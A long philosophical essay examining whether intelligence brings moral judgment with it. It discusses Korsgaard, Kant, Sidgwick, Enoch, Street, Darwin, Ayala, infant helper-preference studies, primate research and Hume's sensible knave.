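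These examples show that people usually respond to one another's reasons, but the argument works only if they have no rational alternative. A person can understand a reason without accepting it. A chess player has to understand why her opponent wants to control the centre of the board, and she uses this understanding to stop him. A torturer may understand the question, admit that he would resent such treatment, and conclude only that he had better avoid being captured. Korsgaard allows that the argument would fail with someone who thought "But then I am me, after all", but says that this never really happens. Perhaps nobody says it about himself alone, but people have often said it about their own nation or race, and the officials at Wannsee could disregard their victims' words without hearing them as noise.

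### The committed mafioso

In a comment published with the lectures in 1996, G. A. Cohen described an idealized mafioso who sees no point in keeping promises because they are promises, or in relieving suffering because it is suffering. He lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires something hideous and he is tempted to run away, he steels himself and does it. He has stepped back from his impulses, he has a practical identity, and he would lose his self-respect if he betrayed it. According to the first three steps, he seems to have an obligation to do the hideous thing.

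In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Thomas Nagel (1996) thinks it is a mistake to begin with identity when explaining how the reflective self determines what its reasons are. Suppose a man accepts death rather than betray several people to their killers. He may feel that he couldn't live with himself if he betrayed them, but that is because the betrayal would be wrong for reasons that concern those people. His picture of himself depends on those reasons and doesn't create them. If Nagel is right, the mafioso's devotion to his code, however deep, gives him no reason to kill anyone.

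This is the more natural description of both men, but it gives up what made Korsgaard's project attractive. Someone who denies that other people's lives give him reasons will want to know why he should believe that they do. Korsgaard complains that philosophers who appeal to such reasons are convinced they exist only because they are already confident in morality.

In her reply to Cohen, she accepted that the mafioso's obligation is real in a sense. But she said he has a deeper obligation to give up the role, because if he kept reflecting he would see that the role conflicts with the value of humanity. *Deep Reflection*, a later defence of her view, also attributes immoral action to inadequate reflection. On this account, the mafioso has the full moral capacity but has stopped exercising it too soon.

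Some gangsters are no doubt like that. But Cohen's may have thought about his life for years and decided that his own humanity matters, along with that of the men sworn to him. To show that he has overlooked something, Korsgaard has to show that valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing his victims', which brings her back to the sixth step.

### A rational being that never suspects a moral law

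Kant himself once allowed that reasoning might not lead to morality. In a note in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), which Korsgaard quotes to reject it, he imagines the most rational being in the world carefully working out how to satisfy as many of its desires as possible. Kant says that it might do this without suspecting that there is a moral law. He adds that if the law were not given to us from within, no amount of subtle reasoning would produce it.

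This being understands its situation, foresees consequences and solves problems, so it is intelligent in the ordinary sense. If such a being is possible, the judgment claim is false as stated, and some further power of reason commits a being to morality. The note is surprising because the preface to the same book, in the older translation titled *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone*, describes man as a free agent who, precisely because he is free, binds himself through his reason to unconditional laws.

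Some scholars have called the note Kant's worst mistake. *Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of 'Humanity'* (2013) presents their argument, which it takes from Allen Wood. A being that chooses and organizes its goals has to compare their value, which requires standards of value. For Kant, morality is the foundation of all such standards, so the being would have to be open to morality. The paper defends Kant by arguing that the being in the note gets its goals from its desires rather than choosing them, and uses reason only to find the means. The *Groundwork* discusses beings that can set their own goals, so the two texts are compatible. In the note, Kant is only warning that beings with purely instrumental reason are possible, as far as we can see, and that we might be such beings ourselves.

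The defence is convincing as an interpretation of Kant. Wood's argument also assumes a lot about value, since someone who compares two jobs by salary and commute is using a standard that isn't moral. In either case, anyone who wants to apply Kant's conclusion to all intelligent beings has to show that intelligence includes the power to set goals freely, rather than just great skill at reaching them.

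### The predisposition to good and the propensity to evil

The note is part of Kant's explanation of why beings who recognize the moral law break it so often. He says human beings have an original predisposition to good with three parts. Animality covers the drives towards survival, reproduction and company. Humanity, in the book's special sense, is a self-love that involves comparing oneself with others. Personality is the capacity to respect the moral law and to treat it as a sufficient motive by itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* describes these predispositions as sources of motivation that people do not generally choose. Kant's account of personality includes his version of the motivation claim and something close to a moral orientation, because he thinks the moral law motivates every human being to some degree.

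He also thinks that every human being has a propensity to evil, which is a tendency to put one's own happiness before the moral law, rather than a desire for evil things. People care about both, but they can't always put both first. A good person pursues her happiness only if the law permits it, while a bad person obeys the law only if it doesn't interfere too much with her happiness.

Kant distinguishes three degrees of the propensity to evil. In frailty, a person adopts the right principle but is too weak to follow it. In impurity, she does what is right but needs motives besides duty, such as the hope of being admired. In depravity, she puts self-love first as a matter of principle. The ambitious magistrate may have reached the third degree even if she has signed only one unjust order. She would have released the man if doing so had not harmed her career, and her many fair decisions may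 all have depended on the same condition.

Kant blames people for the propensity, unlike a predisposition, because he thinks it comes from how they use their freedom. But he denies that human beings can be devils who oppose the law because it is the law. On his view, the wrongdoer accepts the law in general and makes an exception for herself. This resembles Aquinas's view that a sinner loves a lesser good too much, except that Kant locates the fault in the principle she has adopted rather than in the strength of her love. Kant's account describes the magistrate well, but it fits the young Augustine less well, since he said that he enjoyed stealing the pears because it was forbidden.

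The claim that everyone has a propensity to evil needs more support than Kant gives it. He says that the many terrible examples in human history make a formal proof unnecessary. These examples show that evil is common, but the claim that everyone has a flaw in how they choose is much stronger.

### Whether a wrongdoer acts freely

If a free will and a will under moral laws are the same, then a person who breaks those laws might seem not to be free, and it would be unfair to blame her. In *The Kantian Conception of Free Will* (*Mind*, 1888), the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that Kant had used "freedom" in two senses. A person has "Good" or "Rational" freedom to the extent that she acts on reason. "Neutral" or "Moral" freedom is the freedom to choose between good and evil, and she shows it just as much when she chooses evil.

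Sidgwick found that Kant relies on neutral freedom when he writes about responsibility. Kant says that a thief could have refrained from stealing, even though earlier events made the theft inevitable as part of nature, because the thief's whole character results from a free choice that he makes outside time. A saint's character must result from such a choice too. Elsewhere Kant relies on rational freedom, saying that a free will acts according to immutable laws and implying that a man who gives in to desire has let the physical world take charge of him. Sidgwick thought that Kant had to choose between the two. If freedom is neutral, a scoundrel expresses his true self by choosing a bad life as fully as a saint does by choosing a good one, and Kant's inspiring talk of morality as liberation is "idle rhetoric". If freedom is rational, Kant must give up his account of why people are responsible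 for their crimes.

Sidgwick noticed a similar ambiguity in the phrase "a will under moral laws", which could mean a will that always follows those laws or one that ought to follow them but may not. Scholars still disagree about the phrase. Schönecker (2013), in *A free will and a will under moral laws are the same*, rejects the standard reading that Kant means a free will is subject to the law as a command.

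Kant had published an answer of sorts in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), which separates the will that legislates (*Wille*) from the power of choice (*Willkür*). The legislating will is practical reason. It gives the law but doesn't choose actions, so Kant calls it neither free nor unfree. The power of choice adopts maxims, and it is free. The magistrate is bound by her reason not to jail people for her own advantage, but she freely adopts the maxim of protecting her promotion. She is therefore under the law and responsible for breaking it.

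This seems to give Sidgwick the neutral freedom he asked for, but Kant refuses to define freedom as the ability to choose for or against the law. He says that only the freedom to follow reason's law is really an ability, and that the possibility of departing from it is an inability. He differs here from Aristotle, who thought rational capacities are capacities for opposites. An example from arithmetic makes Kant's point more plausible. Someone who can add can also get a sum wrong, but getting it wrong isn't a second skill. She made the mistake, and others can fairly correct her for it, because she was able to do better.

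The distinction answers the charge that Kant's wrongdoers can't be responsible, but it doesn't entirely answer the point about the scoundrel. A person doesn't choose to make a slip in adding, whereas the magistrate carefully words her order to survive an appeal. She resembles an accountant who needs his arithmetic to falsify the books. Korsgaard reads the later Kant as accepting that bad actions also follow a law that the agent chooses or at least allows, the principle of self-love. But she thinks nobody can put self-love above morality with full autonomy, so the choice must be partly the effect of outside influences. To that extent, Sidgwick could ask again how far the magistrate is to blame. Kant himself held that we cannot understand the ultimate ground of such a choice.

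### Why be an agent?

In her later work, Korsgaard puts the Kantian view in terms of what an action is. On her account, a movement counts as a person's action only if she is trying to be effective and the effects are her own. Trying to be effective requires her to take the means to her ends, and for the effects to be her own, she must act on principles she has given herself. These standards are part of acting, much as regard for the rules is part of playing chess. Philosophers call this view constitutivism. It promises an answer to people who ask why they should care about rational standards, because they can't act without being subject to them.

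David Enoch objected in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) that a sceptic can accept the definition without caring whether he meets it. If acting requires these standards, he can be a "shmagent" instead, who does things very much like actions but doesn't share the aims that make someone an agent. Someone who finds herself at a chessboard needs a reason to play before the rules of chess can give her any reason to move a bishop. Enoch thinks she likewise needs a reason to be an agent before the standards of agency can give her any reason to follow them.

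Luca Ferrero gave perhaps the best reply in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009). A person can leave a game of chess and consider from outside whether to go back, but she can't do this with agency, because considering whether to do something is already an exercise of it. This applies equally to the sceptic who asks for a reason to be an agent. Enoch answered that being unable to stop playing a game doesn't give anyone a reason to try to win it.

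Ferrero's reply succeeds against a sceptic who takes part in the discussion while claiming to stand outside it, because the sceptic can't demand a reason and also say that reasons don't matter to him. But the standards he can't escape may be very modest, such as having some goals and taking the means to them, and a professional burglar meets those. To defend morality in this way, a Kantian must show that respect for other people is one of the standards of action. So far, the argument for that has relied on the disputed step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's.

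### A coherent Caligula

Sharon Street doubts that anyone can show that reasoning about action commits a person to morality. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she discusses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who values torturing people above everything else. He knows all the relevant facts, his values are consistent, and he reasons perfectly about what follows from them. Street thinks that such a person would have most reason to go on torturing people and wouldn't be making a mistake, although he would be horrifying and others would have every reason to lock him up.

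A Kantian can reply that describing Caligula as coherent does not make him coherent. One can also describe a mathematician who has found the largest prime number, and the description sounds fine to anyone who doesn't know Euclid's proof that there isn't one. Caligula thinks his wishes are worth satisfying just because they are his, and he knows that his victims' wishes are theirs in the same way. If reasons are shared between people, he contradicts himself each time he ignores his victims' screams.

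The comparison with mathematics is fair, and it shows that the Kantian still needs a proof that convinces people regardless of what they want. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime convinces even people who wish there were one. Nobody has a proof of that kind against Caligula, who can say that his victims have excellent reasons to want him to stop and that he doesn't share them. Until someone finds one, Street's description of him remains believable. She follows Hume in thinking that a person's reasons depend on what that person already values. Most people would recoil from Caligula's life because they started out with different values, many of which she traces to natural selection.

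## The view that moral judgment is a by-product of evolved intelligence

In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin tried to explain how natural selection could have produced an animal that feels it ought to do some things and not others. He proposed that an animal with both social instincts and a nearly human intellect would develop a conscience. Ayala defends a simpler version, in which intelligence alone is enough. Only Ayala's version supports, without qualification, the view that moral judgment is a by-product of intelligence, because Darwin's applies only to animals that already care about their companions.

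### How Darwin gets from instinct to conscience

Social animals enjoy one another's company, feel some sympathy and help one another, though only within their own group. Darwin repeats a naturalist's story about a troop of baboons attacked by dogs in Abyssinia. The troop had reached safety except for one young baboon, and a large male came back down the mountain, walked up to it and led it away. Darwin calls the male a true hero but doesn't call the rescue moral. He says a moral being can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them, and he sees no reason to think that baboons can.

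Memory makes the comparison possible. Hunger, fear and the desire for revenge are strong while they last, but people find it hard to recall them vividly once they pass. Affection for companions and concern for what they think may be weaker at a given moment but hardly ever go away. Suppose a hungry man eats the food his friend was saving. By the next day his hunger is gone and he can scarcely remember how it felt, but he still likes his friend and wants his friend's good opinion. So he wishes he had left the food alone and resolves to do so next time. Darwin calls this conscience, which "looks backwards, and serves as a guide for the future".

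Darwin's best illustration is the swallow, which sometimes migrates while its late brood is still in the nest, leaving the chicks to die. The mother's maternal instinct is probably stronger than her urge to migrate while she is feeding them, but the urge lasts all day, and she leaves at a moment when she can't see them. By the time she reaches the south, the urge has gone. Darwin thinks she would feel agonizing remorse if she then could not stop picturing her chicks dying of cold and hunger. Although she has the affection that remorse requires, she lacks the necessary memory.

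Language and habit complete the process. Once the members of a group can talk, they can tell one another how each ought to act for the common good, and sympathy makes them care about one another's praise and blame. With enough practice, acting this way becomes a habit, so that a hungry man, for example, no longer thinks of stealing.

Without sympathy, the same memory and intellect would produce very little moral judgment. A clever creature that cared for nobody could remember everything it had done and regret only its miscalculations. Darwin describes a man, not necessarily a stupid one, who lacks sympathy and whose bad desires still seem strong to him when he looks back on them. He calls this man "essentially a bad man", restrained only by fear of punishment and the belief that considering others will serve his own interests in the long run.

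The theory explains remorse over a burst of temper or greed much better than remorse over wrongs that serve a lasting desire. Darwin admits that the wish for someone else's property may be as persistent as any desire, and that a person will feel no keen regret if the desire still seems as strong as the social instinct when he recalls it. The ambitious magistrate may have wanted her promotion for ten years before she signed the unjust order, and may enjoy it for another ten. A man who neglects his business to sit with a dying friend may mind the loss of money long after his grief has faded. He may wish he were richer without thinking that he ought to have left the bedside, so how long a feeling lasts doesn't show whether it is the one to follow.

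Darwin could reply that the magistrate would still be uncomfortable if her colleagues found out about the order she signed. She probably would, but that discomfort is shame, which he says relates almost entirely to the judgment of others. If her colleagues would have signed the same order, she has no reason to feel ashamed in front of them.

### Ayala's three conditions

Ayala takes Darwin to mean that the moral sense is a necessary consequence of high intellectual powers. Darwin's proposition, which Ayala quotes, also mentions the social instincts, but Ayala leaves them out when he explains it. Ayala himself argues that human beings make moral judgments because they can foresee the consequences of their actions, make value judgments and choose between alternatives, and that each of these abilities depends on advanced intelligence.

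Ayala considers foresight the most fundamental. Pulling a trigger is a moral action only if the person can anticipate that the bullet will kill somebody. This requires picturing something that hasn't happened yet and seeing one event as a means to another. Ayala thinks this ability evolved together with toolmaking. Walking upright freed our ancestors' hands, and those who could look at a stone and see a future knife survived better and had more children.

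To make value judgments, a person has to prefer some outcomes to others. Ayala holds that this takes abstract thought, because people compare two actions by treating each as an action of a certain kind. Moral judgment also depends on choice. Nobody blames a man for how he digests his food, because he can't do otherwise. Intelligence gives people more choices by letting them mentally explore several courses of action. Ayala accepts that free will is real mainly because everyone seems to experience it, and he concedes that without it morality would be an illusion.

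In *The Biological Roots of Morality*, Ayala (1987) calls the three conditions necessary and "jointly sufficient" for ethical behaviour. By ethical behaviour he means judging actions, not behaving well. He denies that any other animal makes such judgments, even rudimentary ones. He compares the emergence of moral judgment to water, which heats gradually but boils only at 100°C. In his view, a dog that looks guilty when scolded is showing the effects of its genes or its training.

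Ayala calls the moral sense an exaptation, a feature that evolved for one use, or as a side effect of something else, and later acquired a new use. Feathers, for example, seem to have kept animals warm before birds used them to fly. He argues that natural selection favoured intelligence because it helped people make tools, and that moral judgment arose as a by-product. His main reason is that natural selection acts on behaviour, and merely judging an act to be evil would not help anyone survive or have children. He adds that moral judgment could have become useful later, once it led people to cooperate or reduce crime.

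### A planner who cares about nobody

Suppose an intelligent creature has always lived alone on an island and cares about no other creature. It foresees that damming the stream would give it fish in the dry season, which it prefers to going hungry. It considers digging a pond instead, but decides on the dam. When the dam bursts, it judges that it built badly and regrets wasting a month. The creature can foresee, evaluate and choose as well as any human being, but it has made no moral judgments.

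The result is the same if the planner isn't alone. Suppose other people settle downstream and the dam cuts off their water. The planner foresees that they will go thirsty, and may count this as a drawback because they might break the dam. If they are too weak to do that, none of its three abilities makes their thirst matter to it.

Ayala could reply that advanced intelligence brings empathy, since it lets people understand how others are harmed and how they feel. But a person can understand a harm without minding it, and torturers rely on this understanding. Ayala also accepts that other animals seem to have the beginnings of empathy, which suggests that empathy began to evolve before human intelligence did. He defines moral behaviour as action that takes the effects on others into account "in a sympathetic way", but the three conditions don't include this sympathy, which the lone planner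 lacks.

The conditions are more convincing as an account of who can be held responsible. The people downstream could reasonably blame the planner for their thirst, but not a beaver. The planner's dam can therefore be judged morally, but the neighbours make that judgment. The planner might learn to predict which acts they will call wrong, as a traveller learns which hand to eat with, and still see no reason of its own to avoid those acts.

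Ayala has therefore made a good case that moral judgment requires intelligence, but not that intelligence is sufficient for it. To defend the claim that every intelligent being makes moral judgments, one has to show that reason itself produces concern for others, as Kant tried to do. Otherwise, one can follow Darwin and limit the claim to intelligent beings that are already social.

### Whether selection favoured moral judgment directly

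Several of Ayala's opponents reject the view that moral judgment is a side effect. According to the theory of gene–culture coevolution, as Ayala describes it, early human groups differed in customs such as loyalty and sympathy, perhaps as far back as *Homo habilis*, an early toolmaking species. Where such customs were established, people whose genes gave them simple moral emotions did better. These emotions made more demanding customs possible, which favoured stronger emotions, and the cycle repeated over many generations.

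Ayala objects that this process should have led to a nearly universal morality, whereas moral codes vary widely and can change within a generation. This would be a strong objection if selection had favoured particular rules, but it may instead have favoured guilt, indignation and a readiness to learn whatever rules the local group enforces. People with these traits could end up with very different codes. Ayala's own comparison of morality with language supports this reply, because the existence of thousands of languages doesn't show that the capacity for language is a by-product.

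His argument that judging does nothing for survival also assumes that judgments can be separated from what people do. If a hunter's judgment that he ought to share his meat usually leads him to share it, selection can act on the judgment through the sharing. *Normative Judgments, Motivation and Evolution* develops this idea, arguing that if such judgments helped people plan and cooperate by shaping their motivation, people more likely evolved to make judgments that can motivate them directly, since a direct mechanism is more reliable. This would support a version of the motivation claim for human beings, but not for an intelligent being with a different evolutionary history, such as the planner on the island.

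In *Precís of a natural history of human morality*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2018) summarizes his theory that morality arose from cooperation between early humans who had come to depend on partners for food. Two people who hunt together form a joint commitment, in which each has a part to play and may complain if the other wanders off or takes all the meat. Because either could have had the other's part, both can see that the same standards apply to whoever has it. A hunter who deserts his partner can therefore recognize the complaint as fair. Tomasello thinks that larger groups later turned these expectations into rules for everyone.

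Some of his evidence comes from children. In *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (2009), Gräfenhain, Tomasello and colleagues had an adult and a child play a game. Some pairs first agreed to play together, while others just played side by side. A second adult then offered a more exciting game. Three- and four-year-olds who had made the agreement were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for instance by saying something or handing over the toy.

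Partners in a joint commitment hold themselves to a standard that they also apply to each other, which the lone planner did not do. But the standard covers only the partners. Two burglars can keep their promises to each other and divide the takings fairly, but their agreement does not protect the household they rob.

### Infants, helpers and hinderers

If selection favoured moral responses directly, some of them might appear before children have had much chance to learn them. The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007) by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down from above. When the researchers offered the infants both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

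Later researchers have struggled to repeat this. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) showed animated videos to infants of 14 to 16 months, with detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. Sixteen of the 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. The largest attempt came from ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant studies in many laboratories. According to *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months and could use the results of 567. Of those 567 infants, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper.

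Infants may still prefer helpers under other conditions. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) found this preference using a scene with a ball instead of a hill, and measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. The paper suggests that the ball scene may have a larger effect, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. But the infants did not reliably evaluate characters who behaved inconsistently, and adults often have to judge people who have behaved both well and badly. The consortium's own overview, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, warns that current methods have limitations that larger samples alone cannot resolve.

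In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) showed five-day-old babies pairs of simple looping videos, side by side, in two trials of up to a minute each. In one pair, one video showed a grey ball approaching another ball, and the other showed it moving away. In another pair, one video showed a ball pushing a struggling climber up a slope, and the other showed it pushing the climber down. For each social pair, 18 newborns watched those videos and 18 others watched a matching pair in which the second ball was an inert object.

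| What the newborns saw | Average looking time | Newborns who looked longer at the kinder event |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching or avoiding another ball | 44.5 and 25.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
| The same movements with an inert ball | 30.6 and 30.8 seconds | 8 of 18 |
| Helping or hindering a climber | 45.6 and 30.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
| The same movements with an inert ball | 31.6 and 37.5 seconds | 6 of 18 |
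| Helping or hindering, repeated with new babies | 45.2 and 28.2 seconds | 14 of 18 |

The controls make it less likely that the newborns simply liked upward movement. But the groups were small, and in the original helping experiment the difference appeared only in the first trial. Geraci and colleagues registered their plan for the repeat in advance, but they could not repeat the control because the lead researcher changed universities and lost access to newborns.

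A newborn who looks longer at helping may not approve of it, since people also stare at things they dislike. Geraci and colleagues say it is still an open question whether infants' earliest responses are truly moral. Older infants may not be judging the helper's character either. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) considers the possibility that infants who see one individual help another conclude that the helper cares about that individual in particular. An infant could make this inference without regarding the helper as good, just as someone who sees a man carry a child home may conclude only that he is her father.

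These results don't show whether Ayala or his rivals are right. A five-day-old cannot foresee consequences or weigh alternatives, so Ayala would not expect it to make moral judgments, and he could accept that newborns attend to helping. If the newborn result holds up, it fits Darwin's account slightly better, because he expected social feeling to come first and the intellect to turn it into conscience later. The ManyBabies result barely weakens his account, since he never claimed that a conscience exists before memory and language have developed.

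### Helping and the thought that one ought to help

The primatologist Frans de Waal looked for the origins of morality in other primates. *Morality and the Social Instincts* (de Waal, 2005) argues that human morality is continuous with the social lives of apes and monkeys, not a thin veneer over a selfish nature. De Waal (2013) reviews evidence that primates make up after conflicts, protest at unequal shares and break up fights among others. He concludes that they act to restore their relationships to an ideal state, and so have a kind of norm.

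Some of this evidence has more than one explanation. Ayala discusses experiments by Sarah Brosnan and de Waal in which capuchin monkeys refused to keep trading with a researcher after seeing another monkey get a better reward for the same effort. The monkeys may have been protesting against unfairness, but a monkey offered cucumber when it wants a grape may simply be disappointed. Silberberg and colleagues found that capuchins rejected the poorer reward whenever a better one was in sight, even if no other monkey received it. Capuchins are also less closely related to humans than the apes are, and similar experiments on chimpanzees have faced a similar challenge.

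The philosophical difficulty would remain even if all these observations were secure. Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, complains that biologists look for the content of morality, such as helping and sharing, and neglect its form. They miss what she calls normative self-government, the capacity to be moved to act by the thought that one ought to. Suppose two people stop to help a lost child. One feels pity. The other is tired and irritated, feels no pity, and stops because he thinks he ought to. An observer who recorded only their behaviour would see no difference, but only the irritated man shows this capacity. For Korsgaard, it depends on the power to step back from one's impulses, which is also the starting point of her argument from reflection.

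She gives Darwin credit for trying to explain the capacity, which most of his recent followers have not done, but finds his explanation unsatisfactory. Darwin thinks the word "ought" implies little more than awareness of a rule of conduct, wherever the rule came from, and notes that people even say a pointer ought to point. But a man can know the rule that a gentleman must fight a duel when insulted, and feel ashamed of refusing, yet believe that he ought to refuse. Darwin's theory explains why the shame hurts, but not how the man can judge that the rule is a bad one and act on that judgment.

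Korsgaard speculates, drawing on Nietzsche and Freud, that moral motivation began when our ancestors turned the instincts of dominance on themselves. A low-ranking animal holds back from food because a higher-ranking one is present, and she thinks this deference resembles respect for authority. An animal that could exert such authority over its own impulses would have taken a step towards governing itself.

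Mihailov (2015), in *Does the Origin of Normativity Stem from the Internalization of Dominance Hierarchies?*, doubts that the deference is more than caution. He cites an experiment by Coe and Rosenblum in which low-ranking male macaques kept away from females while the dominant male watched from a transparent box. They began to mate as soon as the researchers removed him. An animal that obeys only when watched has not internalized the rule. Young rhesus monkeys ignore rank until their third or fourth year and then learn it mainly through punishment. Mihailov thinks human collaboration is a more promising place to look for the origin of normativity, a view close to Tomasello's.

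### What a bee would think right

The capacity to act on an "ought" can lead people to follow terrible rules. Darwin reports a story from Dr Landor, a magistrate in Western Australia. An Aboriginal man on Landor's farm had lost a wife to disease and said that duty to her required him to spear a woman from a distant tribe. Landor threatened him with life in prison if he did. The man stayed for some months but grew very thin, saying that he couldn't rest or eat because his wife's spirit was haunting him. He then disappeared for over a year and returned in good health, and another of his wives said that he had killed a woman. The story is second-hand and comes from a colonial official, so it may not be accurate. If it is, the man committed murder because he thought he ought to, despite a strong threat.

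Ayala would say that biology gave this man the capacity to judge and his culture gave him the norm. He thinks norms change quickly because people can learn them from anyone but inherit genes only from their parents. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's observation that Western societies have come to treat smoking as immoral and divorce as a personal choice. Biology sets only loose limits on norms. A code that went wholly against human nature would not last long, but some norms do nothing for survival and reproduction, or even hinder them.

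Darwin argued that a different biology could have produced a different morality. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Worker bees kill drones, and queens kill rival queens, because this benefits the hive. A bee with a human intellect would have a lasting instinct to serve the hive and perhaps a passing reluctance to kill a particular brother. She would have a conscience by Darwin's definition, because she would later feel remorse if she spared him.

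The example shocked some of his readers. Frances Power Cobbe, a religious writer, rebuked Darwin for making the bees' brutality moral, as the Darwin Correspondence Project recounts, and *The Times* condemned his theory for undermining social order. Cobbe predicted that general acceptance of the theory would destroy human virtue. Darwin replied that he hoped few people's belief in virtue rested on so weak a foundation. Her worry was about the effects of believing the theory, so it could be justified even if the theory were true.

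Sidgwick raised a more interesting objection when he said he felt sure that "a superior bee" would look for a milder way to control its population. Darwin answered that human beings, judging by the habits of what he called savages, had often controlled theirs by killing infant girls. That is a fair reminder of what intelligent creatures can do, but Sidgwick was asking what they would conclude if they thought harder, and many societies that once accepted infanticide now treat it as murder.

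Darwin believed that intelligence improves morality. He thought other peoples had low morality, and blamed much of this on reasoning too weak to trace the consequences of their customs. He relied on travellers' reports and shared many of their prejudices. He also thought that as tribes joined into nations, each person would see by "the simplest reason" that they should extend their sympathies to fellow citizens they had never met. In his view, only an artificial barrier would then keep those sympathies from reaching people of all nations and races.

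A superior bee could use her intelligence in the first of these ways. She might calculate that the hive gains nothing by killing the drones in a year with plenty of honey, which would give her a reason to spare them. This corrects a mistake about what benefits the hive, but the hive's benefit remains the standard. She would need some sympathy for the drones themselves to object to the killing when the hive does gain. Darwin's argument about nations also relies on such sympathy, since people who already care about their neighbours can notice that strangers suffer in the same way. Bees who felt nothing for any individual bee would have no sympathy to extend.

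If Darwin is right about the bees, the accuracy claim is less secure than his optimism suggests. More intelligence helps a creature work out what its existing concerns require, and sometimes notice that it has applied them inconsistently. The conscientious magistrate who learned at school to discount people from one province might change her mind this way, because she already cares about the liberty of everyone else. A bee with no such concern for its brothers might only become better at choosing which of them to kill.

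## The view that intelligence serves any aim

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that any creature that reasons about what to do starts from something it already wants, fears or cares about, and that reasoning only helps it get or avoid that thing. A bee that cared nothing for its brothers could therefore become cleverer without becoming any kinder to them, and a brilliant person could have kind aims or monstrous ones.

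### Hume's argument

Hume set out the argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). It has four steps.

1. Reasoning tells people what is true, including what causes what.
2. Truths alone don't move anyone to act.
3. Moral judgments do move people to act.
4. So people don't reach moral judgments by reasoning alone.

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, defends the first two steps by examining the kinds of reasoning people do. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to pay what he owes, and the arithmetic alone would never make him pay. Reasoning about causes works similarly. Someone who learns that a mushroom causes vomiting won't eat it, but only because he doesn't want to vomit. Hume says that the connection between a cause and its effect could not concern people who were indifferent to both.

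Hume infers that reasoning can't hold a desire back either, because only an opposite impulse could do that. He thinks that when people say reason got the better of their anger, it was a calm passion that did so, such as kindness to children or the love of life. People mistake calm passions for reasoning, in his view, because they hardly feel them. This is why he wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

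Hume thinks a passion can be unreasonable in only two ways. It can rest on a false belief, as when someone is afraid of a burglar who isn't there, or it can lead a person to choose means that won't work. Otherwise, there is no mistake to correct. He says it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He says the same about choosing his own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease, so the remark isn't a defense of selfishness, though people quote it as one. He also says it about preferring what he knows to be his own lesser good, which Socrates thought nobody could do.

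Korsgaard's reply to sceptics about morality therefore has less force against Hume, because it works only against people who accept that reason requires prudence, and Hume doesn't. Hume's position has a drawback, though. A man who wants to be healthy more than anything, knows that he must exercise, and stays on the sofa all year seems to be making some kind of mistake, but Hume has to say that one of the man's desires is merely stronger than the other.

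In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume uses experience to support the third step. He says that nobody would teach morality if it had no influence, and that people often hold back from an action because they think it unjust. He concludes that an active principle can't be founded on an inactive one.

Showing that moral judgments often move people isn't enough for Hume's conclusion. The merchant's calculation of what he owes also moves him, because he wants to pay. If most people want to do what is right, a judgment of injustice reached purely by reasoning would move them in the same way. Hume needs moral judgments to move people without help from a separate desire. Kant's followers can agree that they do but reject his second step, that reason alone can't move people, because they think practical reason supplies motives of its own.

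Another of Hume's arguments doesn't depend on motivation. He asks the reader to examine a wilful murder and find the fact that makes it vicious. There are passions, motives, intentions and a death, but he thinks the vice appears only when the reader looks inward and finds a feeling of disapproval. He compares a child who murders a parent to a sapling that grows up and kills the oak it came from. The comparison is poor because only the child means to kill, and people can discover that difference by reasoning. But two people could agree about every fact in a murder, including the intention, and one could still feel nothing about it. Hume would say that this person has missed no fact, while his opponents think the person has missed the most important one, that the murder was wrong.

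### The sensible knave

In the conclusion (Section 9) of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes a "sensible knave" who agrees that society would collapse if nobody respected property and that honesty is generally the best policy. He follows the rule except when he can gain a good deal without noticeably harming the social order. If he were clearing a dead client's house and found an envelope of cash that nobody else knew about, he would take it.

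Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be difficult to find one that convinces him. He then says that honest people are too disgusted by treachery to be tempted by money, and that they enjoy peace of mind. Knaves, he says, mean to cheat in moderation, but sooner or later they give in to temptation and ruin themselves. Even the successful ones have given up a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

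Only the point about temptation implies that the knave has miscalculated. Suppose each of his frauds carries a one per cent risk of exposure. If he commits fifty, his chance of being caught at least once is about 40 per cent, which he may overlook if he thinks only about the next fraud. But a more intelligent knave will calculate this and stop after five, when the chance is about 5 per cent. The ambitious magistrate takes the same sort of care when she words her unjust order so that no higher court will overturn it.

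The other considerations appeal to what honest people value. A thief who doesn't care about being honest keeps his peace of mind. Not every thief wants trinkets, either, since the money in the envelope might pay for his daughter's operation. A Kantian will say that he relies on other people's honesty while exempting himself. This is certainly unfair, but he can admit that. He would contradict himself only if he also claimed to be entitled to the money, and he needn't.

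If Hume is right about reasoning, the knave need not have reasoned badly. Hume condemns him anyway, because he distinguishes blame from error. He says that someone who is wrong about the facts deserves pity more than blame. The knave can be right about all the facts and still lack a motive that decent people have.

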